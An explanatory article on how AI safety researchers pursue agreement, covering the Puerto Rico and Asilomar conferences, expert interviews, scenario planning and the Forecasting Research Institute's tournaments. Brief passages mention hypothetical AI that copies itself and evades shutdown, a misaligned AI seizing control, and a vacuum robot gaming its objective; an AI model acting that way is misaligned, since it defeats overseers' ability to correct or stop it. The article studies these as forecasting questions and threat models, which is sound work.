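# How AI safety researchers try to agree on scenarios and governance measures: working groups, seminars and conferences

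## What AI safety researchers are trying to agree on, and by what means

AI safety is a field of research and policy work on the harm that artificial intelligence could cause, especially accidents, misuse or loss of control on a scale that threatens whole societies. Since about 2015, people in the field have held conferences, seminars, working groups and polls to try to get closer to agreement on which AI futures matter most and which measures deserve effort. They then take any agreement they reach to governments and the public.

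The researchers, policy analysts, funders and organisers who do this work are usually called the AI safety community. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) traces the community to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about machines far more capable than people as a possible cause of human extinction. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* then turned this concern into five technical problems that machine learning researchers could work on. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, supplied a moral argument for putting this risk ahead of others. According to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, the ideas spread through career advice, web forums, AI forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Princeton CITP, a centre for technology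 policy, points out that members now work across the technology industry, universities and policy organisations, so a view that takes hold in this fairly small group can appear in several influential places at once.

Researchers disagree about who belongs to the AI safety community. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that defining AI safety as any project that aims to reduce harm from AI clashes with how many of the field's own researchers and organisations talk. That definition would include AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies bias, fairness and accountability in systems already in use. The two fields mostly work separately. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within safety or within ethics. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026)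 used a language model to score how far 3,536 papers engaged with the other field, and classed 95.4% as disengaged. That figure probably overstates the hostility between the fields, since a paper about a new way to test a model may ignore AI ethics simply because its subject is something else. Still, a meeting of "AI safety experts" may well reach agreement without anyone from AI ethics taking part.

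Organisers have practical reasons for wanting agreement anyway. People and money are scarce, so backing one line of work means not backing another. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, a poll from late 2022, names limited "strategic clarity" as a key bottleneck, meaning that people who were ready to act did not know which intermediate goals would help. Agreement also matters for government policy. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the quarrel between AI safety and AI ethics as a struggle over attention and funding that increasingly shapes which risks governments put first. An official who hears two answers from the experts can pick either or neither. Many in the field also think time is short, because they expect AI to match people at nearly all work within about ten years.

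### What a group can agree on

A scenario describes how AI development and society's response to it might unfold. People use scenarios for planning, and a scenario need not be a prediction. A group may agree that one is likely, or only that it is bad enough to prepare for even if its probability is only one in twenty. A group may also agree on research priorities, such as whether the next hundred researchers should study the inner workings of models or test their behaviour from outside. Or it may agree to back a governance intervention, which is a rule, institution, agreement or company practice intended to reduce risk, such as a law that makes developers publish their safety tests. Agreement on one of these does not settle the others. For example, two people who both expect AI to outstrip human ability by 2032 can still disagree about whether to halt its development.

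The word "consensus" also has several meanings. It can mean shared belief, where each member of the group would give the same answer if asked alone. It can mean a text that everyone accepts, even if they read its key phrase differently or dislike half of it. It can also mean that when the group is polled, the answers fall within a narrow range. The range matters more than the average. If half of a group puts a risk at 1% and the other half puts it at 50%, the average is about 25%, which is not close to anyone's estimate.

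People can agree on measures while disagreeing about the scenario, as happened after two widely read works appeared in April 2025. *AI 2027*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and others, described AI systems that take over AI research and race past human ability within about a year. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI will spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. That July, Larsen and Kapoor attended a two-day workshop at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, where participants looked for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none. Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who also attended, drafted a joint statement, and the five writers named above rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as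 *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

The long-run disagreement did not shrink. The three *AI 2027* writers gave 2030, 2033 and 2035 as their median dates for AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, only faster and cheaper. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to go on outperforming the best AIs in many jobs for at least 50 years. Yet in Asterisk all of them support mandatory disclosure of safety measures, independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise inside government, and all of them oppose giving current AIs autonomous control of critical systems such as nuclear weapons. They could agree because each measure is worth having whichever side is right. Outsiders need warning if automated research sets off runaway progress, and disclosure would help regulators with more ordinary failures even if it doesn't. The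 list includes no measure that would be useful only if one side is right, such as a halt to development.

### The formats

A working group is a small set of people who meet repeatedly on one question, usually over months, and write something at the end. It can show how far people converge once they know each other's arguments well, but not whether people outside the group would agree with them. In a seminar series, several speakers present to roughly the same audience. This spreads concepts and brings out objections, but usually nobody records what the audience believed before and after.

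An invitation conference gathers a larger group for one or more days, often under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants report what someone said but not who said it. Foresight Institute's *Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) documents one yearly series on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most kinds of task. In 2017 the participants drafted policy scenarios for different AI time frames, in 2018 they worked on coordination, and in June 2019 they met in San Francisco to discuss cooperation. Such a meeting shows what the invited group will discuss and perhaps endorse. Because the organisers chose the group, any agreement may be a selection effect, reflecting who came rather than what the wider field thinks.

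At a drafting workshop, participants negotiate the wording of a statement. They leave with an exact text and a list of people who support it, which a minister's office can use, but the text tends to say only what the most reluctant signer will accept. An expert poll, in which people answer the same questions separately, is the only format that measures disagreement directly. In a Delphi poll, the experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the group's reasons. A poll cannot show what the experts who don't respond think. *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance* asked 229 people, among other things, how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and 107 answered. That is a decent response rate, but more than half of the people invited did not answer, and the organisers had chosen whom to invite.

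### Scenario planning

Forecasters estimate how probable an event is or when it will happen, while scenario planners describe several futures and ask which strategies work across them. Convergence Analysis, a research group that promotes scenario planning, begins its argument with the poor record of AI forecasting. Experts' answers differ so widely that most of them must be wrong, and they change with the phrasing of the question. Forecasters also normally start from a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, but there is none for how often a civilisation survives the arrival of transformative AI (AI that changes society as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did). On yes-or-no questions about AI, users of the forecasting site Metaculus had a Brier score of 0.207. This score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted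 as 1 or 0. A perfect forecaster would score 0, and someone who always answered "50%" would score 0.25.

The planner begins by choosing strategic parameters, uncertain features of the world that affect which measures make sense. One might be when AGI arrives, with the values "in about 5 years", "in about 20 years" and "business as usual". Another might be how hard it is to make AI safe, with an optimistic, an intermediate and a pessimistic value. Crossing the two gives a grid of nine scenarios, which helps the planner see how the parameters interact. For example, an early arrival might be preferable if safety turns out to be easy, since the benefits come sooner, even though twenty years of warning looks better than five when timing is considered alone.

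In each scenario, the planner then tests a strategy against threat models, which describe the causal steps by which AI could lead to a catastrophe, and theories of victory, which describe how humanity gets through safely. A strategy that held the chance of catastrophe at 1% a year would still leave a total risk of 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%, over a century. Convergence Analysis would therefore like a theory of victory to keep lowering the yearly risk.

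The number of combinations also limits the method. In a study of European competition law, Hua and Belfield used four parameters with three values each and one with six, which makes 3<sup>4</sup> × 6 = 486 combinations. They mostly analysed the parameters one at a time instead, which misses the interactions. Kilian and colleagues had 14 parameters and 15,116,544 combinations. They polled experts about each parameter and used a computer to reduce the answers to four typical scenarios, but those scenarios are only as good as the experts' forecasts, and the exercise began from distrust of such forecasts. Forecasts are also needed whenever a strategy works in some scenarios and fails in others, because somebody then has to judge which scenarios are likelier. The method appeals to divided groups because people who will never agree on a date may still agree on a list of futures, and sometimes on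 a measure that suits most of those futures.

### How divided the field is

*Big Picture AI Safety* (McLean, 2024) reports 17 interviews that McLean held with AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 for the research organisation FAR AI. He asked what the first human-level AI would look like, how AI might cause an existential catastrophe and what mistakes the field had made. He also asked people to imagine that the AI safety community had prevented a catastrophe, and to say what it had done.

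McLean concluded that there was "more disagreement than I was expecting" among the researchers. Seven expected human-level AI to resemble the language models of the time, while four expected something quite different. Seven accepted, to some degree, the field's standard story, in which an AI with the wrong goals seizes control, and two rejected it. Seven stressed regulation, while two were unenthusiastic about it. Three wanted to slow AI development down, and three thought that campaigning for a pause was a mistake. There was no consensus on the field's past mistakes, though nine complained of too much abstract theory and eight of insularity. Four thought that too many people adopt the views of a few leading figures, which can produce consensus before the evidence supports it.

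These counts are minimums, since not every topic came up in every interview. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an old and influential organisation in the field, was available, and every interviewee took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. A sample with more of the institute's allies or more outright sceptics would presumably have been even more divided.

A later study, *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), looked beyond the safety community to AI researchers in general. (Krueger had been one of McLean's 17.) The team invited 182 people and interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025, for 40 to 60 minutes each. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three came from elsewhere in industry and two came from nonprofits.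 The team found seven of the 25 through papers on self-improving AI and related subjects, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and professional contacts.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason, given in 18 transcripts, was that it would amplify every other risk. In 17, participants worried that AI would advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it. The recruitment method probably raised the figure of 20, since people who agree to spend an hour discussing self-improving AI are likely to think it matters. Field and colleagues sought out critics and asked participants to suggest people who disagreed with them, and they make no claim about a consensus among AI researchers.

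Beyond that, participants disagreed about when AI would automate research and how quickly things would move afterwards. Company researchers mostly saw a clear path of steady improvements, while academics more often saw obstacles that would take new ideas to overcome. Sixteen transcripts contain technical doubts about explosive growth, although only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself. Many participants therefore thought the scenario important without being convinced of it. Their surroundings seem to influence their views. Company researchers said their leaders encouraged discussion of such scenarios, whereas one doctoral student said that raising them in a university risks getting a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

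They also disagreed about red lines, which the interviewers defined as limits that should trigger a big response from developers or governments when AI crosses them. Public statements often use the term more strictly, for something that must never happen. Even supporters thought that the more precisely a government defines a red line, for example as a score on a particular test, the less closely it matches the danger it is meant to represent. They also thought that compliance would be hard to check, and that a line set too early would block useful work while one set too late would be useless.

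Transparency measures had more support. According to the study's summary, almost all participants favoured them, for example compulsory reporting on how far a company has automated its research, although only five clearly said they preferred transparency to fixed thresholds. People who disagreed about the scenario supported transparency, as in the joint statement of November 2025. Agreeing on it partly means leaving the harder questions until later. One participant from a nonprofit said that reporting and monitoring would let people see what was happening and make informed decisions as things developed.

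## The Puerto Rico and Asilomar conferences, 2015 and 2017

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, held two invitation-only conferences that brought leading AI researchers together with people who feared that AI might one day escape human control. The first took place in Puerto Rico in January 2015 and led to an open letter and a grant programme. The second took place in January 2017 at the Asilomar conference grounds in California, where participants voted on principles for AI development and approved 23.

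### Puerto Rico and the open letter

At the time, AI researchers interested in the dangers of superhuman AI risked looking foolish. Slate Star Codex's *Notes From The Asilomar Conference On Beneficial AI* (2017), a blog post by one of the guests, repeats a story from a talk at the second conference about a postdoc who studied the subject without telling his professor, and later learned that the professor was studying it in secret too. When people hide an opinion like this, a meeting can change what they say and do without changing anyone's mind.

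The Future of Life Institute (FLI) chose a scientific committee that mainstream researchers would respect. Nine of its eleven members worked in AI, among them the three founders of DeepMind, Google's director of research Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell, who wrote the field's standard textbook with Norvig. The group photograph in FLI's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows about 80 people, including economists, lawyers, Elon Musk, and the two writers whose work had started the safety community, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky. FLI kept journalists out and promised not to share anyone's remarks without permission. Only one of the five half-day sessions dealt with an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself far past human ability. The others covered economics, law and ethics, the prospects for human-level AI, and an overview of all these themes.

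By 11 January more than 70 people had signed an open letter, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) by CSER, a Cambridge centre that studies existential risk and had helped pay for the conference. The letter eventually received 11,251 signatures. In it, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signers declared a "broad consensus", but only that AI research was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. They recommended research to make AI systems robust and beneficial, and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". The letter gives no date for human-level AI and doesn't mention superintelligence or extinction, so Yann LeCun of Facebook, who has long dismissed fears of an AI takeover, could sign it alongside Yudkowsky.

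The more contentious material went into a longer document with the same title, which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) drafted and many of the conference guests commented on. (Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, is FLI's president and later helped to organise the Singapore meetings on AI safety.) The short-term part covers jobs, law and four technical problems:

- **Verification** means proving that a system meets its formal requirements.
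- **Validity** means making sure that those requirements were the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner that has to collect as much dirt as possible can dump its dirt on the floor and collect it again.
- **Security** means keeping attackers from manipulating the system.
- **Control** means that people can still correct the system once it is running.

The long-term part covers the same four problems for AI that surpasses people at most mental tasks. Researchers disagreed widely about whether such AI would arrive in the foreseeable future, so the drafters argued that the probability "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest investment, just as people insure a house that will probably never burn down. This argument works only because the investment is small, and it gives someone who puts the chance at 2% no reason to accept an expensive measure, such as slowing AI development.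 Even so, some people called the agenda "anti-AI". Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) strongly denied this in the published version, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*.

### The grants

Musk responded to the letter within days by committing $10 million. He said he agreed with the leading AI researchers who were calling AI safety important. Kumar (2015), in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial*, reports that nearly 300 teams applied for grants, and that in July FLI chose 37 to share about $7 million. Their projects included AI that learns what people want by watching them, ways for AI to explain its decisions, and human control over weapons.

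Open Philanthropy, a foundation that contributed $1,186,000 to the grants, reviewed the results in its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017). By FLI's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organised or attended 87 workshops. The foundation's staff thought four projects were especially likely to help the field grow, and another nine were promising enough that the foundation might have funded them itself. They also thought eight grants had gone to people in effective altruism who would probably have done similar work anyway. They had become more worried about proposals that mention AI safety but only continue the researchers' existing work. These doubts deserve some weight because they come from a co-funder that let FLI's staff review the text before publication. If they are right, the paper count overstates how many researchers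 the letter had won over.

### The 1975 precedent

In February 1975, molecular biologists met at Asilomar to decide how to handle recombinant DNA, which combines pieces of DNA from different organisms. AI safety researchers had been studying that meeting as a possible model before FLI's 2017 conference there. In *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Katja Grace (2015) asked how closely the 1975 meeting resembled preparations for advanced AI and whether it had worked. She attended both of FLI's conferences.

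In July 1974, a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments. Scientists everywhere observed it, even though some disagreed with it. In February 1975, about 150 people, including 16 journalists according to *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025), met to decide whether the halt should end. They replaced it with guidelines that required stricter containment for riskier experiments and ruled out a few altogether. The US National Institutes of Health then made the guidelines a condition of funding. Companies followed them too, apparently because of social pressure.

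The organisers had restricted the agenda to biological hazards, explicitly excluding the genetic engineering of humans and military uses of the technology. This left out some of what worried the public most, but biologists had the expertise to answer the remaining questions, such as which experiments needed which kind of laboratory. Grace mentions a later attempt to copy the process for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because the disputed issues were not scientific.

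The 1975 agreement was also less tidy than its reputation suggests. The organisers expected no consensus and planned to present the recommendations as their own statement, without a vote. Participants insisted on voting and backed the text overwhelmingly, though James Watson, Joshua Lederberg and Stanley Cohen voted against it. The organisers then edited the text further, to some participants' annoyance, and declined to publish a dissenting working group's view at length. Grace concludes that the dangers were probably close to non-existent, so the case is not evidence that such a meeting can avert a disaster. The scientists did, however, agree on specific restrictions and keep to them. Hurlbut (2025), in *Taking responsibility*, sees the meeting's legacy as this approach of scientists governing themselves, rather than the particular rules.

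FLI's 2017 meeting shared a location and the idea that researchers should govern themselves with the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, but the two had little else in common. The 2017 agenda ranged from unemployment and privacy to autonomous weapons and superintelligence. Nobody had halted any research beforehand, and no funding agency was prepared to enforce the outcome.

### How the 23 principles were chosen

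The conference ran from 5 to 8 January 2017, straight after a workshop for the grant recipients. Conn (2017), in *Beneficial AI 2017*, names more than 150 people who came, among them Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, and Musk. FLI wanted to find out whether the AI community had a shared vision at all, and the Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how it went about this:

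1. The organisers read existing reports on AI's opportunities and threats and compiled a long list of opinions on how to manage the technology.
2. They condensed the list into draft principles by looking for overlaps.
3. Before the conference they surveyed the people who were coming, asked for improvements and additions, and revised the draft heavily.
4. At Asilomar, small groups discussed the draft. They improved some principles, added several, and in some cases wrote competing versions of the same one.
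5. The organisers then surveyed all the participants on every version of every principle, and kept a principle only if at least 90% supported it.

In the Slate Star Codex author's small group, a Harvard philosophy professor calmly led everyone to answers that seemed obviously correct in hindsight. Other groups "did everything short of come to blows", and some guests rolled their eyes at the exercise. The author thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", such as that everybody should benefit from AI.

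A 90% threshold tends to produce sentences that people with opposite views can sign, since any wording that one participant in eight rejects will fail. The Capability Caution principle, for example, says that because there is no consensus, "we should avoid strong assumptions regarding upper limits on future AI capabilities." Two computer scientists signed despite disagreeing about which danger deserved attention. Dan Weld of the University of Washington told FLI that he agreed with the principle because scientists should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI was an urgent worry, since he was much more concerned about lost jobs and terrorists. Roman Yampolskiy of the University of Louisville took the same sentence as a reason to assume that AI will become as capable as possible and to prepare for that.

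Other principles don't specify the quantity that researchers dispute. Under one principle, risks should be met with planning and mitigation "commensurate with their expected impact", which is roughly the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. A researcher who thinks catastrophe is almost impossible can endorse this and do almost nothing. A few principles are more definite. Under one of these, it should be possible to find out why an AI system caused harm whenever it does so, which developers of large neural networks still often cannot do.

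### Vagueness and the guest list

Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher who had attended the Puerto Rico conference and signed the 2015 letter, refused to sign the principles. In *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017), he pointed out that people have conflicting interests, so requiring AI to conform to human values does not settle whose values it should follow. Sharing prosperity could mean subsistence payments for people who lose their jobs and enormous wealth for the owners of AI. He argued that unless the public knew what advanced systems were for and how they worked, it would have to trust a technological elite to resolve these ambiguities fairly.

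Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and one of FLI's founders, defended the vagueness in an interview with Gizmodo. He said of the principle that research should aim at beneficial intelligence, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He mainly wanted developers to start thinking about consequences as well as performance. This is a reasonable defence of a first step, but it does not answer Hibbard's objection, because a company can think about consequences and still interpret every ambiguity in its own favour. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who took part, told Gizmodo that participants had talked a lot about aligning AI with human values but little about what those values are.

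Hibbard also objected to the guest list. FLI had not invited him in 2017, nor David Hanson and Ben Goertzel, who had argued alongside him for transparency. He wrote that any of them could have pressed for a strong transparency principle at the meeting. Slate Star Codex describes the participants as mostly American and European, and reports that they realised they lacked comparable contacts among Chinese and Russian researchers, whom they would need to prevent an arms race. Aguirre answered that FLI hoped to involve very diverse groups while grounding the process in the knowledge of the people who build AI. The guest list did extend beyond the safety community. It included Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, who study AI's effects on society, as well as the head of the American Civil Liberties Union and the head of Human Rights Watch's work on weapons. But FLI chose the voters, so the 90%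 agreement may partly be a selection effect.

Even the attendees may have agreed less than the vote suggested. According to Slate Star Codex, the conference did a great job of convincing everyone that everyone else valued alignment research, "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". The remark was meant partly as praise. The impression of agreement would have been enough for the postdoc and his professor.

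### What the principles led to

Soon after publication, the Asilomar principles had nearly 2,300 signatures by Gizmodo's count, including 880 from AI and robotics researchers. By 2023 almost 1,800 researchers and almost 4,000 other people had signed, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). FLI calls the principles formative for many later efforts in AI ethics and governance. Scholars who survey those efforts tend to cite the principles as one of many lists, along with others such as the Montréal Declaration.

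California's legislature endorsed the principles on 30 August 2018, when the Senate passed a resolution that the Assembly had approved in June. Nobody in either house voted against it. The resolution expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and public policy, but is not binding. In August 2023 the Assembly passed an almost identical resolution by 74 votes to 0. It then went to the Senate's judiciary committee, the last step listed in the California State Legislature's *ACR 96* (2023). The analysis for the Assembly committee had found the principles as relevant as in 2017, even though ChatGPT and its rivals had appeared since then, which suggests that the principles were too general to give legislators much guidance.

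An effect on companies is harder to find. One principle reads, "Teams developing AI systems should actively cooperate to avoid corner-cutting on safety standards." Hassabis, Altman, Amodei and Musk, who were all at Asilomar, went on to lead four companies that are racing to build the most capable models, and it is difficult to name a release that any of them delayed because of this principle. The Asilomar principles include no penalties, no body to check compliance and no procedure for updates. The Future of Life Institute conceded in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) that they set no enforceable rules.

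Lin argued that norms can work without penalties. The United States had not signed the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, he said, but abided by it anyway because breaking such a strong norm would have serious consequences. The comparison is not very encouraging for AI, because outsiders can find a landmine, whereas a company that skips a safety test does so in private. Critics would also struggle to show that a company had broken a principle that everyone interprets differently. The biologists in 1975, by contrast, had precise rules and a funder that would withhold money.

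FLI later made more specific demands. In a 2023 letter, for example, it called for a pause in training the most powerful systems. In February 2026, after the US Department of War issued an ultimatum, Tegmark said that people's safety and basic rights "must not be at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and called on lawmakers to write red lines into law.

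## The Forecasting Research Institute's tournament and adversarial collaboration

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how to make predictions more accurate, asked people for probabilities so that any change of mind would be visible, whereas the Asilomar organisers had counted how many people would accept a statement. In 2022 FRI held a large tournament in which forecasters and experts argued about threats to humanity. In 2023 it brought together 22 people with opposite views of AI for eight weeks of closer discussion. Neither exercise brought the two sides much closer, and FRI tried to find out why.

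### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. About half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, generalists with an excellent record in forecasting competitions. Most questions in those competitions concern politics or economics and resolve within a year or two. The other participants were experts on AI, biological threats, climate change or nuclear war. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with FRI, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but these figures are probably swapped, since 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions.

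Participants first made forecasts alone. They then discussed the questions online in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organisers merged each superforecaster team with an expert team, and the members debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

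FRI could not pay forecasters in 2022 for being right about 2100, so it used reciprocal scoring for questions that ran past 2030. Participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer, and those who came closest scored best. FRI also gave prizes for good written arguments. Its call for volunteers, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, had said that teams would write explanations meant to change other people's minds.

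The median forecasts on AI at the end of the tournament were:

| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, and it counted any fall in the population below 5,000 as extinction. About 30 AI experts answered, so their medians are less certain than those of the superforecasters.

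Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They say this would be puzzling if the participants had been weighing the evidence methodically, but less so if people look for evidence that confirms what they already think, especially when they run no risk of being embarrassed by the right answer. In support, they point out that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated how worried other participants were. The first observation is weaker evidence than the second, because someone who sincerely expects dangerous AI to arrive in the 2040s would also give a low probability for 2030 and a high one for 2100.

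Different expectations about when artificial general intelligence will arrive don't explain much of the gap either. In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked participants to assume that it would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median probability of human extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. The experts' figure was still six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times.

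Participants who were good at predicting other people's answers tended to be less worried. Among the top fifth of experts, the median probability given for extinction by 2100 was only 0.24%, but that group was just five people, so the result gives little reason to trust the lower numbers. Superforecasters scored better than experts overall only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a fairly small social group whose members had been discussing forecasts with each other for years.

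Some readers blamed the tournament itself. Scott Alexander suggested in *The Extinction Tournament* (Astral Codex Ten, July 2023) that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months was too little time to absorb them while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, a participant, admitted that he had mostly forgotten that smart people could think recent AI advances were hype, so he was not ready to argue with them. If they were right, better arguments and more time should have closed the gap.

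### Eight weeks of closer argument

FRI tested this in April and May 2023 with an adversarial collaboration, a project in which people who disagree work together to find out what would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how FRI chose two groups of 11 people. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had given AI less than a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100 and had explained their reasons well. The concerned group were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them, and FRI expected all of them to put the risk above 10%. Because FRI picked people who were far apart, the project could only show whether the gap between them would shrink, not how divided experts are in general.

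Sceptics and concerned participants discussed whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its yearly economic output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The sceptics read a series of essays making the case for concern, and most sceptics also questioned experts from Google DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

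Between the start and the end, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The debate explains little of even these small changes. Six people in the concerned group lowered their estimates, and three of them said they had done so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Only one mentioned better understanding the disputed question of how often other species had died out after humans appeared.

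The groups also did not simply misunderstand each other. In a closing survey, participants on each side described the other side's best arguments much as its own members did. The concerned participants knew that the sceptics thought killing every human would be very hard and that too many things would have to go wrong at once. The sceptics knew that the concerned group worried about rapid progress and about companies with reasons to be careless. But the sceptics' account of the case for concern left out at least one argument, that survival also requires many things to go right, as a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's online summary noticed. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding "moderate", which seems fair, since people can repeat an argument without understanding why others find it convincing.

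### How to compute the value of a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger disputed question. Participants and staff proposed about 250 cruxes about AI, nearly all of which would resolve by 2030. FRI then collected forecasts on the most promising ones. For each, participants estimated the probability that the event in question would happen and the existential risk if it did.

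Rosenberg and colleagues explain their measure, the value of information, with an imaginary forecaster, Alice, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. The proposed crux is whether AI will show by 2030 that it can copy itself and avoid shutdown. Alice thinks there is a 35% chance of this, and if it happens, she will raise her estimate of the risk of catastrophe to 28%.

These three numbers determine what Alice's estimate should be if the event doesn't happen. Her current estimate has to be the average of her two possible later estimates, weighted by their probabilities, because otherwise she would already expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Without the event, her estimate must therefore fall to (20 − 0.35 × 28) / 0.65, or about 15.7%.

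The next step is to work out how much uncertainty the answer would remove. The usual measure of uncertainty about a yes-or-no question is its entropy:

H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

Entropy is zero when the probability p is 0 or 1 and highest when p is 50%. With logarithms to base 10, which reproduce the study's figures, Alice's entropy is 0.2173 at her current 20%. It would be 0.2575 at 28%, after a "yes", and 0.1887 at 15.7%, after a "no". A "yes" would leave her less certain than before because it would bring her closer to 50%. The weighted average is 0.35 × 0.2575 + 0.65 × 0.1887 = 0.2128, so she can expect the answer to reduce her entropy by 0.0045. That is about 2% of the 0.2173 that an infallible oracle would remove by telling her whether the catastrophe was coming.

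Even two per cent would have put this question among the concerned group's best. A question scores well only if its answer is uncertain and would change the forecast. For example, the median sceptic would raise their forecast from 0.1% to 1.3% if AI caused two separate disasters by 2030, the second deadlier than the first. But the sceptics put the chance of this at about 0.25%, so they expected to learn almost nothing from finding out whether it happened.

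FRI also measured how much the answer to a question could be expected to reduce disagreement between two people, which it called the question's value of discrimination. Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%, but both think catastrophe is likely if AI causes explosive economic growth by 2030 and unlikely otherwise. They disagree about the risk because they disagree about whether that growth will happen. Once they find out, most of their disagreement will disappear.

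### The best cruxes

FRI found no question like Alice and Bob's. These are some of the highest-scoring questions that resolve by 2030, with the share of a person's uncertainty that the answer would be expected to remove, as a median for each group:

| Question | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers say they have halved their estimate of the risk? | 2.43% | 0% |
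| Will major powers officially be at war with each other for at least a year? | 2.04% | 0% |
| Will evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown? | 1.35% | 0.90% |
| Will the median superforecaster put AI extinction by 2100 at 5% or more? | 0.43% | 1.15% |
| Will superforecasters be over 90% sure that a technology able to cause extinction will exist by 2100? | 0% | 0.45% |

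Each group's top question was whether the people it already agreed with would change their minds. This could be conformity, but Rosenberg and colleagues think participants more likely saw such a change as a sign of surprising new information. That is reasonable if participants trust those people's judgement. It also means that each side was waiting for its own experts to change their minds, and the sceptics would have learned nothing if the ones who did were alignment researchers, who study how to make AI pursue the goals that people intend.

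The evaluators' question was the best one for bringing the groups together. It asks whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar body will reach this finding by the end of 2030. The concerned group gave this a 25% chance and the sceptics gave it 1%. The median sceptic found theoretical arguments unconvincing but would raise their estimate of the risk tenfold, to 1%, after such a demonstration. The concerned group would worry somewhat less if years of progress passed without one. Learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair, one from each group, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%.

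Several popular topics turned out to be useless as cruxes. The concerned group thought there was an 80% chance that by 2030 the US government would require AI systems to be tested before release, while the sceptics put it at 10%. Yet the median person in each group would not change their estimate of existential risk at all after learning the answer. The same was true of whether US economic growth would average 4% a year.

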